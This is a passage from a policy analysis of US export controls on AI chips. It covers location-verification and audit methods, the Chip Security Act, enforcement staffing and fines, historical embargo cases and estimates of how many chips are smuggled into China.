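The ratings are based on the two researchers' judgement, not on tests, and some look generous. A "high" rating is supposed to mean that even a state-backed buyer would struggle to evade the method, yet nobody has used return requests or timing checks to enforce export controls. Smugglers of Supermicro servers also allegedly defeated an on-site inspection by using non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers.

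The ten methods are also less independent than they look. Five of them (the document checks, both kinds of customer check, the end-use cross-check and the compute audit) depend mainly on business records, which the same well-built front company could falsify. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Three more depend on what an inspector can see, and only the return request and the timing check use evidence from the chip itself. The list therefore contains perhaps three or four separate kinds of barrier.

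Under a return request, BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or trade office. That is too little time to bring smuggled chips back from China unnoticed. If a tenth of a data centre's chips are missing, a request for 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The burden on honest owners would be small, because operators already have to replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. But the register does not exist, and embassy staff would have to learn to recognise counterfeit chips.

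Avellar and Grunewald recommend using the methods in sequence. Timing checks would run continuously because they are cheap, occasional video inspections would confirm the results, and inspectors would travel only to high-risk sites or where something looked wrong. They draw this lesson partly from Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the sites the government had declared and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency now combines inspections with much broader information about what a country can do. Chip inspectors could repeat the early mistake, since they would learn nothing about an undeclared warehouse by visiting a data centre that still has all its chips.

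### Timing a chip's reply

A timing check works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives an answer two milliseconds later, the round trip can be at most 400 kilometres, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. The chip signs its answer with a secret key held in its hardware, so that another computer near the server cannot answer for it.

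Several servers in different places can narrow the location down further, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. In experiments reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), the method located a chip to within 79 kilometres where servers were close together and 298 kilometres where they were sparse. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This precision is more than enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centres in the same city it is in.

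A quick answer shows that the chip is near, because its owner cannot make the answer arrive faster than physics allows. A slow answer shows very little, since the owner may have delayed it. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler with a fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is. This works only if officials convert time into distance using the slower speeds typical of the public internet. Assuming the fastest speed physically possible prevents it, but enlarges the area in which the chip might be. A smuggler could also take over one of the servers.

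The simplest way to evade a timing check is to disconnect the chip. Officials would then learn only that a chip registered in Malaysia had stopped responding, which helps if someone goes to look. A timing check also cannot find a chip that is still in a crate, or show who is using one that is switched on. It would therefore do little about offshore rental, because the rented chips are in their permitted location.

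Cost is hardly an obstacle to location verification. Avellar and Grunewald put it at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have already demonstrated the technique on H100s. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, but gave no starting date. Voltgrid News reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, far fewer than the 14.3 million AI accelerators that CSIS estimates are in the United States alone. The software relies on signed identity reports, which Nvidia supports only for its two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so this check would not cover the H100s and H200s already abroad.

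### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress since May 2025, would make checks like these a legal requirement. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* notes that the bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

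The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives seem to have disagreed. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that they had said in technical discussions, though never in writing, that of course they could do it.

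By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed on December 3 to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

How much the act would add depends on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that any one of several options would satisfy the March text, including "periodic" audits or inventories. An owner who knows when the auditor is coming can borrow chips for the day. If the department chooses scheduled checks, the act will mostly add more paperwork of the kind smugglers already know how to get around. A timing requirement would add a different kind of barrier.

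More ambitious hardware will take longer to arrive. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classified 20 mechanisms by feasibility and found that those most useful for verifying a treaty were the least mature. For example, on-chip meters that count calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to come into wide use. Ansari argues for hardware that reveals tampering, because nobody can guarantee that hardware will prevent it. This is a sensible standard, provided someone inspects the hardware.

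### Agents, budgets and fines

Few people are available to do so. BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them abroad, according to reporting by The Atlantic summarised in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said at a congressional hearing in February 2026 that only 11 officers were checking how overseas buyers used American goods (*US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* gives 25, possibly because it includes unfilled posts. Either number is tiny for an agency that covers all civilian goods with military uses.

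According to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, the administration asked Congress to raise the agency's budget from $235 million to $450 million for 2027, partly to pay for nearly 290 more agents and 40 more officers abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. Meanwhile, former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months, and The Atlantic reported that the Commerce Department had assigned some agents to guard the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department said the assignments were temporary and cited threats against him. Using three or four agents at a time as bodyguards barely reduces the number available, but the loss of chip specialists is close to what Reason meant by a latent condition. The same small staff reviews licences, follows up red flags and investigates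 front companies, so a shortage weakens all these layers at once.

Fines have grown much faster than staff. BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. BIS imposed another $258 million in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, apparently nearly all of it through a $252 million settlement with the toolmaker Applied Materials. Such fines should make large American companies more careful, but they do much less to deter a broker in Southeast Asia, whom prosecutors cannot arrest without another government's help.

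David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, suggested at the February hearing that penalties could start at four times the value of the illegal sale, or $120,000 for a $30,000 chip. A 5% chance of that penalty adds $6,000 to the smuggler's expected costs, and a 1% chance adds only $1,200. Heavier fines will therefore achieve little unless BIS also detects more sales. Paying informers is one cheap way to do that. A bill that the Senate passed in May 2026 would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected, as *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reported. On a fine the size of Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million, enough that any employee of a smuggling ring might report the others. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS accredit private auditors, though no accreditation scheme exists yet.

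### From chipmaking tools to data centres

The idea of layering controls along the supply chain predates the 2022 rules. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) proposed that the United States and its allies deny China the most advanced lithography machines and materials, and restrict design software if that failed. China would then still need foreign chips, so the allies could control dangerous uses by limiting sales to particular buyers and large purchases of cloud computing. Khan would still have allowed most commercial chip sales. American policy has since restricted chips more than Khan advised and, for years, restricted cloud computing less.

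Domestic production is the route where the controls are most layered. Huawei needs lithography machines, other chipmaking tools and HBM for every AI chip, so the effects of controls on these inputs multiply, and a workaround that obtains one input does not supply the others. The main gap is that SMIC still uses DUV machines.

Several of these inputs come from allied countries, whose laws fit American policy badly. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* found that allies generally have no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and that none had publicly placed restrictions like those of the Entity List on Chinese AI and chip companies. Most built their systems around international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and civilian goods with military uses. Adding an item to its list can take three years and needs the consent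 of every member, including Russia. Allies can still act alone, as the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023 when they restricted chipmaking tools under existing laws. CSIS concludes that the gaps are only partly explained by a lack of legal powers, and that willingness and enforcement capacity also matter.

Congress is losing patience with this. The Match Act, which Eastland reports is going into the same defence bill, would give the administration time to negotiate with allies, then require it to impose controls on their companies anyway. An earlier version would have banned ASML and others from servicing restricted machines in China, but lawmakers softened it to require American permission instead. Coercion may close a gap in the written rules, but Dutch and Japanese officials would still do much of the checking, and they would probably check less carefully for a policy they did not choose.

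Licensing sales of finished chips can outweigh the effect of many other controls. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The approved companies included some with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. If the chips had shipped, enforcement against smuggling would not have kept that computing power out of China.

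The controls do worst on speed. Khan listed cloud access as a possible target in January 2021, but BIS didn't restrict offshore rental until November 2026, almost six years later. Action against Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of supplying China with restricted chips, was also slow. The Commerce Department says it began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. BIS didn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 23, 2026, though a smuggler can register a replacement company in days.

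Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a different complaint about timing, that Washington changes course too often for its allies to plan. The two complaints are compatible, since a government can close gaps quickly while keeping its overall aim steady. The paper argues that chip controls alone will fail and proposes three layers: limits on the compute available for training powerful models, restrictions on who may run queries on them and at what scale, and identity checks for cloud customers. It says all three would be much harder to get around than one or two, but will work only if allies adopt them together.

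The proposal would close gaps, but the effects of its three layers would not multiply as Chatham House suggests. A Chinese laboratory that trains its own model at home on smuggled chips avoids the cloud check and does not need permission to query an American model. Only the limit on training compute applies to it, and enforcing that limit would depend on the chip controls that Chatham House considers inadequate. The other two layers cover separate routes, offshore rental and distillation. They are worthwhile because buyers move to whichever route is open, but they do not make smuggling harder.

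Dallas argues in *Rethinking Export Controls* that a large American share of a market gives the United States power over China only if the product belongs to a linear supply chain and China cannot reach its goal without the chain's end product. Where companies develop technology together in loose networks, a buyer may redesign the product or reach the same goal another way, so a control that looked decisive may rest on a "mirage" choke point.

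The first condition holds fairly well for the leading chips, given ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. The second is more doubtful, because a developer can also build a capable AI system with larger numbers of weaker chips, better algorithms or distillation. Dallas's objection is therefore strongest against the belief that denying developers a particular chip will stop them from building such a system. It is less effective against the claim that the alternatives cost more and take longer, and most defenders of partial enforcement need only that claim.

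## Earlier export controls: the Soviet Union, nuclear technology, supercomputers and Russia

Earlier export controls give some idea of how much more the alternatives to a controlled product can cost and how much longer they can take. Western governments have restricted exports of computers to the Soviet bloc, enrichment equipment to would-be nuclear powers, processors to Chinese supercomputing centres and thousands of industrial goods to Russia. Some goods got through every one of these controls, but not all the buyers found good substitutes.

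### CoCom and the Soviet lag in computing

The United States and its allies ran their Cold War technology embargo through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which they founded in 1949 and dissolved in 1994. Its membership grew to every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its decisions had to be unanimous, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

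CoCom's members never quite agreed on the embargo's purpose. In *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of CoCom, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno distinguishes economic warfare, which aims to weaken the target's whole economy, from a strategic embargo, which withholds only goods of fairly direct military use. The United States began with economic warfare. Western European governments had more trade to lose and preferred a strategic embargo, so the lists of controlled goods shrank in 1954 and again in 1958. Mastanduno attributes much of CoCom's later weakness to the United States, which sought many exceptions for its own exporters in the 1970s and so made it harder to refuse other members' requests. Dutch officials could raise a similar objection today, since they restrict ASML's exports while the United States licenses exports of H200 chips.

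In 1976, a Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive, argued that export controls should protect American lead time, since its members did not expect to keep technology from the Soviet Union for good. They recommended guarding design and manufacturing know-how more closely than finished products. A Soviet ministry that bought a whole factory, with Western engineers to train the staff, could make and improve its own computers instead of having only the ones it bought, and no promise about end use would take the knowledge back. By this reasoning, controlling chipmaking tools matters more than controlling chips. AI chips don't fit the distinction neatly, though, because they are finished products that RAND also compares to factory equipment.

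Soviet agencies got round the embargo through legal purchases, front companies and espionage. In the best-known case, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, used false export papers in the early 1980s to supply a Leningrad shipyard with computer-controlled milling machines for shaping submarine propellers. CoCom learned of the sale only in late 1985, from an informant. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although these had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. The sale included only a handful of machines, but machine tools last for many years.

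A National Academies panel estimated in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) that US export controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The panel supported restrictions on the Soviet bloc but thought the control lists were too long and allied enforcement was too uneven.

Soviet computing fell behind the West's. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first copies, in a family of machines called Ryad, came out in the early 1970s, seven or eight years after the originals. Western estimates in the 1980s commonly put the overall lag at five to ten years.

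Soviet decisions caused much of this lag. Soviet engineers had designed capable machines in the 1960s, among them the BESM-6, but the decision to copy IBM pushed that work aside. Copying would have kept Soviet computers behind even without an embargo, because engineers had to wait for each IBM machine before they could take it apart and reproduce it. Factory managers, whose bonuses depended on meeting output targets, had little reason to install computers. In 1970 the Soviet leadership declined to pay for the full national computer network that the mathematician Viktor Glushkov had proposed. CoCom also contributed to the lag by making imported computers and production equipment scarce. The five to ten years therefore reflect both the embargo and Soviet planning, and there is no clean way to separate their effects.

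### Nuclear technology

Researchers disagree more sharply about nuclear controls. A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which separates the lighter isotope that sustains the chain reaction from the heavier one. American officials began to treat the centrifuge as a serious risk in 1960. A State Department adviser warned that countries could use it "either openly or secretly", according to a document published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Denying the technology to other countries became American policy.

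Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that the policy has outlived its usefulness. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He found that nearly every state could now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or any material that suppliers could withhold. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. He attributes this to countries becoming more capable while the technology stayed the same. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. If so, it lasted between ten and thirty years after Washington began to worry about the technology.

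Yet the number of nuclear powers grew more slowly once suppliers started to coordinate. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) counts seven states that acquired the bomb from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990, and one, North Korea, from 1991 to 2014. At the 1945–1974 rate, about nine states would have acquired it from 1975 to 2014 instead of three. She attributes much of the slowdown to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a cartel of exporting countries that the United States and the Soviet Union began to organise in 1975. The group restricted sales of plants for enriching uranium and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

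India had benefited greatly from the earlier uncontrolled competition among suppliers. Homi Bhabha, the head of its nuclear programme, let each supplier know that others were interested. Britain provided the design for a research reactor in 1955, on better terms than France had offered. When Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow that year, American officials feared a Soviet offer, and the United States then helped Canada supply a larger reactor. American companies later built India's first nuclear power stations and, according to Gheorghe, helped with its first reprocessing plant. India produced plutonium in 1964 and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

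The drop in the number of new nuclear powers after 1974 suggests that supplier controls may have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but it rests on few cases. Gheorghe's early rate would have produced about four new nuclear powers between 1975 and 1990. There were two, and the difference could easily be luck. Some slowdown was also likely whatever the suppliers did, because several of the states that most wanted a bomb already had one.

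Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, also finds that later projects took longer, but explains the change differently. He identifies 17 serious attempts to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, in about 17 years, six failed, and Iran's was still under way when he wrote. Outside the Beltway's *Iran Nukes* quotes him as saying that, of the six failures, only Iraq had made much progress.

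Hymans blames bad management. Most of the early projects were in developed countries whose institutions let scientists run their own work, while most of the later ones were in developing countries whose rulers interfered. The countries that failed were on average richer at the start than those that succeeded, so money was not the obstacle. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium. China, poor and diplomatically isolated, exploded its first bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its own target. General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, protected his experts from Mao's politics.

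His main argument against crediting the controls is that projects had already slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, when the international regime was too weak to uncover Iraq's secret programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was also incomplete at first, partly because of France's position, and began to work properly only in the 1990s. But a would-be nuclear power could escape the inspectors and still find little for sale, because Gheorghe's data show that new sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after 1975.

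Iraq's failure shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Gheorghe, in *Market of Doom*, groups Iraq with Brazil as latecomers that ran into supplier discipline. Hymans calls Iraq a classic case of mismanagement, but he also describes a programme that came to depend on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers, which is what defenders of export controls hope will happen. Kemp likewise told MIT News that technology barriers can make a badly run programme's problems worse. A reasonable reading is that denial delayed weak programmes a good deal and strong ones much less. Even if controls were the only reason projects took longer, which is unlikely, they added about ten years to the successful ones, of which there were only three.

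### The 2015 supercomputer ban and Sunway TaihuLight

In April 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors to four Chinese supercomputing centres. American officials said China was using Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer, for work on nuclear explosives (CIO, *China builds world's fastest supercomputer without U.S. chips*). Fourteen months later a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers at 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion calculations a second. *China Tops U.S. in Supercomputers* (Merritt, 2016) described it as the first Chinese supercomputer to use processors both designed and made in China.

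China took about a decade to develop TaihuLight's processor, the SW26010, and most of that work came before the ban, so this isn't a clear case of a ban producing its own substitute. The SW26010 was the fourth generation of the ShenWei family, which went back at least to 2006, according to insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016). An earlier Sunway machine had used the third generation in 2011. That chip had 16 cores and reached about 140 billion calculations a second, according to TOP500 News' *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*. Five years later, the SW26010 had 260 cores and managed just over 3 trillion, more than twenty times as many. The 14 months after the ban were too short to design a processor, manufacture more than 40,000 of them and assemble the fastest computer in the world. CDRinfo judged at the time that the embargo probably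 had no effect on TaihuLight, though it did prompt a more concerted Chinese effort to make such chips.

Tianhe-2 is a better test of the ban itself. Its operators had planned to upgrade it with Intel's next processor, Knights Landing. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps compile the TOP500, told the SC16 supercomputing conference in 2016 that after the ban China invested heavily in research and began replacing Intel's chips with its own designs. The upgraded machine, with a Chinese accelerator, appeared in the TOP500 list of June 2018, more than three years after the ban, at about 61 petaflops. On this evidence, the ban delayed one computer by up to three years and led China to develop a second line of its own processors.

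TaihuLight's chip could calculate much faster than it could fetch data. It matched Knights Landing at 3 trillion calculations a second, but Rupp (2016) points out that it lacked the large caches (fast memory on the chip itself) of Intel's processors and that each quarter of the chip could draw only 34 gigabytes a second from main memory. To run at full speed, the chip therefore had to do about 22 calculations for every byte it fetched. Programs that need more data per calculation run far below that speed. An implicit solver, a type of physical simulation program, sustained about 1.5 petaflops on TaihuLight, little more than 1% of the machine's theoretical peak. But such programs run well below peak on most supercomputers, and Dongarra thought TaihuLight's results on real applications showed that it was no "stunt machine".

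The ban that preceded TaihuLight covered only sales of Intel's processors to four buyers. It did not stop Chinese chipmakers from buying foreign tools, so Chinese engineers with a mature design could have it manufactured. The controls since 2022 also restrict those tools, so TaihuLight is better evidence of Chinese design skill than of how fast a Chinese factory can replace TSMC.

### Russia since 2022

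After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other governments banned exports to Russia of goods ranging from microchips to machine tools. Researchers have used Russian customs records and the export figures of Russia's trading partners to measure the results in more detail than for any earlier embargo.

*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) studied all the banned goods, which had made up 36% of Russia's imports by value before the war. It compared sanctioned and unsanctioned goods before and after the invasion. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) followed brands instead of countries, because many Western-branded goods come from Chinese factories. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a report from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, focused on 50 types of goods that Western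 governments consider critical to Russia's war effort.

| Study | Goods and period | Effect on imports | Effect on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egorov and colleagues | All sanctioned goods, to the end of 2023 | Down 55% from sanctioning countries; down 27% from all countries | Not the focus |
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Western-branded goods, to the end of 2023 | Direct trade down about 70% | Up about 25% relative to other brands |
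| Risinger and Hilgenstock | 50 war-critical types of goods, to 2025 | Down by more than half in value | Below 50% above world prices for most of the war |

An earlier paper, *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023), found that new supply routes around the sanctions took about two to four months to emerge. European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia, jumped as soon as the sanctions began, and some of the goods seem to have been "lost" while crossing Russia. But this trade replaced only about 10% of the sanctioned goods that Europe had sold directly to Russia. Larger flows went through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Chupilkin and colleagues found that 69% of Russian importers of Western brands used at least one combination of product, brand and exporting country that had not existed before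 the sanctions. The middlemen's share of the trade rose for more than a year, then levelled off in mid-2023.

Egorov and colleagues estimate that rerouting offset only about half of the fall, even once the routes had settled. The brand data give a similar total, but more of it comes from substitution. Middlemen replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade in industrial and dual-use goods under Western brands. Switching to Chinese and other neutral brands replaced another 39% for industrial goods but only 23% for dual-use technology. Egorov and colleagues found little genuine switching to goods made in friendly countries. The studies may disagree partly because they define origin differently, since a Western-branded phone from a Chinese factory counts as Western in one and Chinese in the other.

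*High-priority battlefield items and television sets*, from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), supports the first step of this account. It finds that exports from sanctioning countries fell drastically, and fell furthest for sanctioned goods. Russian manufacturers filled some of the gaps, in no obvious pattern. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russian struggling with import substitution, study finds*, the BOFIT economist Heli Simola found that they had failed to replace imported cables, which are simple, but had succeeded with fairly complex receiving and transmitting equipment. So the technical difficulty of a product is a poor guide to how long it will take to replace.

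Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times as much for war-critical goods as China's other customers did, a premium of about 300%. Yet Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war. Both figures can be true because Chinese goods are often cheap. If China usually charges $25 for a part that costs $100 on average worldwide, and charges Russia $100, Russia pays 300% more than China's other customers but no more than the world price. Russia also paid China a premium before the war, perhaps because Russian companies ordered better versions. The results depend heavily on how researchers treat outliers and combine different products, and the overall premium appears to have fallen in recent months.

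A premium of 25% to 50% is close to the 37.5% in the earlier smuggling example, but price alone cannot explain what happened to Russian imports. A buyer with a fixed budget who pays a premium gets fewer goods but spends the same total. Russia spent less than half as much on war-critical goods as it had before, even though prices were higher and it was in the middle of a military build-up. Some trade may be missing from the records, though Risinger and Hilgenstock believe they cover 97% to 98% of it. More likely, many goods were not available to Russian buyers at any reasonable price because suppliers, banks or shippers refused to deal with them. Caulkins and Reuter drew the same distinction between expensive petrol and no petrol, and it suggests that the premium on smuggled goods understates a control's effect.

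Companies that chose to withdraw from Russia added to the shortage. Imports fell most for brands whose owners announced a permanent exit and least for those whose owners were delaying. The withdrawals also gave middlemen more business. Compared with neutral brands, the middlemen's share rose by 44 percentage points for brands whose owners were leaving and 21 points for those whose owners were delaying.

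The shortage hurt production. Russian companies that had imported sanctioned goods before the war lost about 14% of their revenue relative to other companies in 2022 and 2023, according to Egorov and colleagues, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. Competitors did not make up for the lost revenue. The affected companies also won 31% less in government contracts by value, so the state does not seem to have rescued them.

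The Russian army's supplies are harder to cut off. Ukrainian officials regularly find Western components in Russian weapons. Russia also increased its imports of computer-controlled machine tools, which its arms factories need, even though it paid China about four times what other customers paid. A government at war will outbid other buyers for the few things it needs most, which fits the earlier argument that higher prices deter military buyers least.

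### What carries over to AI chips

AI chips go out of date much faster than most of the goods in these cases. The speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic, which AI developers use heavily, has doubled every 1.43 years, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. At that rate, a four-year-old chip does about a seventh of the work of a new one. A centrifuge built to a 1960s design still enriches uranium as well as it ever did. Scientific supercomputers go out of date more slowly than AI chips, because the speed of Nvidia's chips in the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use has doubled only every two to four years. TaihuLight, with its original hardware, still ranked 24th in the world in November 2025, according to Lafayette's *National Supercomputing Centre and Sunway TaihuLight*. An AI developer has to buy new chips every few years to keep up, so a single successful smuggling operation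 matters less than the Toshiba sale did, and enforcers get repeated chances to interrupt the supply.

Kemp's explanation for the failure of nuclear controls, that the technology stood still while buyers improved, therefore applies only in part. It applies to a country trying to reach a fixed level of AI capability, but not to one competing for the best chips. Soviet-style copying would work very badly in that competition because, at the pace of recent years, a chipmaker seven years behind would be selling chips about thirty times slower than Nvidia's.

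The quantity needed also matters. TaihuLight needed 40,960 processors, and the Chinese state could pay for them whether or not they were good value. CSIS estimates that China had 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, more than a hundred times as many. When a whole industry needs a good in bulk, the lost output of Russian companies is a better guide to the effect of export controls than the Western parts in Russian missiles.

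China also has few alternative suppliers. Russia could turn to China, and India could use the rivalry between Britain and France, but no country outside the American-led supply chain sells chips like Nvidia's in large numbers. Chinese buyers can get foreign chips through middlemen, as Russian buyers did, but they have no foreign suppliers comparable to the neutral brands that replaced 23% to 39% of Russia's lost trade. Replacements have to come mainly from Chinese designers and factories.

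The older cases are least reliable as guides to China's own designers and factories. Soviet planners gave up their own best designs, and Iraq's rulers wore down their own scientists. China has a huge electronics industry, competing companies and a record of long-term state projects, including its first atomic bomb and ten years of work on ShenWei processors. The Soviet lag of five to ten years is therefore probably too long a forecast for China in chip design. It may be a better guide for manufacturing, where the United States and its allies now withhold tools that China could buy in 2015.

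None of the earlier cases involved anything like offshore rental of computing power. A Soviet shipyard could not remotely operate a milling machine in Finland to shape its propellers, and Iraq could not remotely enrich uranium in another country's centrifuges. Russian importers needed two to four months to open new routes for physical goods, whereas a Chinese company with an account at an overseas data centre can start work as soon as chips are available. The Russian rerouting figures therefore probably understate how quickly Chinese developers could replace banned imports, at least until the rental rule of November 2026.

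## How many chips are smuggled, and at what price

Researchers have to estimate AI chip smuggling from indictments, news reports and online advertisements. Nobody publishes a record of it comparable to the Russian customs data that economists used to measure leaks in the sanctions on Russia. The most detailed attempt, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate, which excludes offshore rental, equals about a third of the compute inside China at that time.

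### From the seller's side

Epoch AI makes two estimates of the number of smuggled chips, one from evidence about how chips leave legitimate suppliers and one from evidence about the Chinese market. Almost every smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supplier and passes through that market, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts from 12 alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, the smallest of which involves a student and six chips. Together, the cases involve about 157,000 chips. Many are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is faster than the H100, so the total is equal to 282,000 H100e. Two cases, involving servers made by the American company Supermicro and chips imported by Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of that computing power.

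Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between zero and 50,000 of the chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centres. It then cuts the total by about a fifth to allow for inaccurate reporting, and divides the result by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has become public. Its central estimate of that rate is about 25%, with a range from 10% to either 60% or 80% (the paper gives both upper figures).

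The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. In a rough calculation, adding the midpoints for the two big cases to the ten smaller ones gives about 190,000 H100e, and the discount for inaccurate reporting cuts this to 152,000. If that is a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. With a detection rate of 10% the total would be 1.5 million, and with 80% it would be 190,000. The full simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain number, gives 530,000.

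Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and reasons that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, since catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. An arrest in October 2026 fits this reasoning. US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns a California computer company, with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The case came too late for the database and would add perhaps 12,000 H100e. But a tax office receives returns from most of the people it polices, while BIS receives no comparable filing from a broker in Southeast Asia, so the true rate could easily be lower. Even at 25%, about 460,000 H100e would have gone undetected, more than three times the alleged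 Supermicro diversion.

Investigators may know about some smuggling that the public doesn't. People familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement arm told CBS News that 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips had stalled there (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). A spokesman for the commerce secretary called the allegation that the secretary interfered "completely false". If the insiders are right, investigators suspected much more smuggling than outside researchers could count, though not every suspicion would have proved correct.

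### From the buyer's side

Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that the US restricts, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months when the H20 ban increased demand. It adds roughly a fifth for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The result is 700,000 H100e (range 230,000 to 2.3 million).

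The simulation combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate because indictments list specific quantities. The combined figure of 660,000 is still closer to the resale estimate, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and a single high draw can pull an average up.

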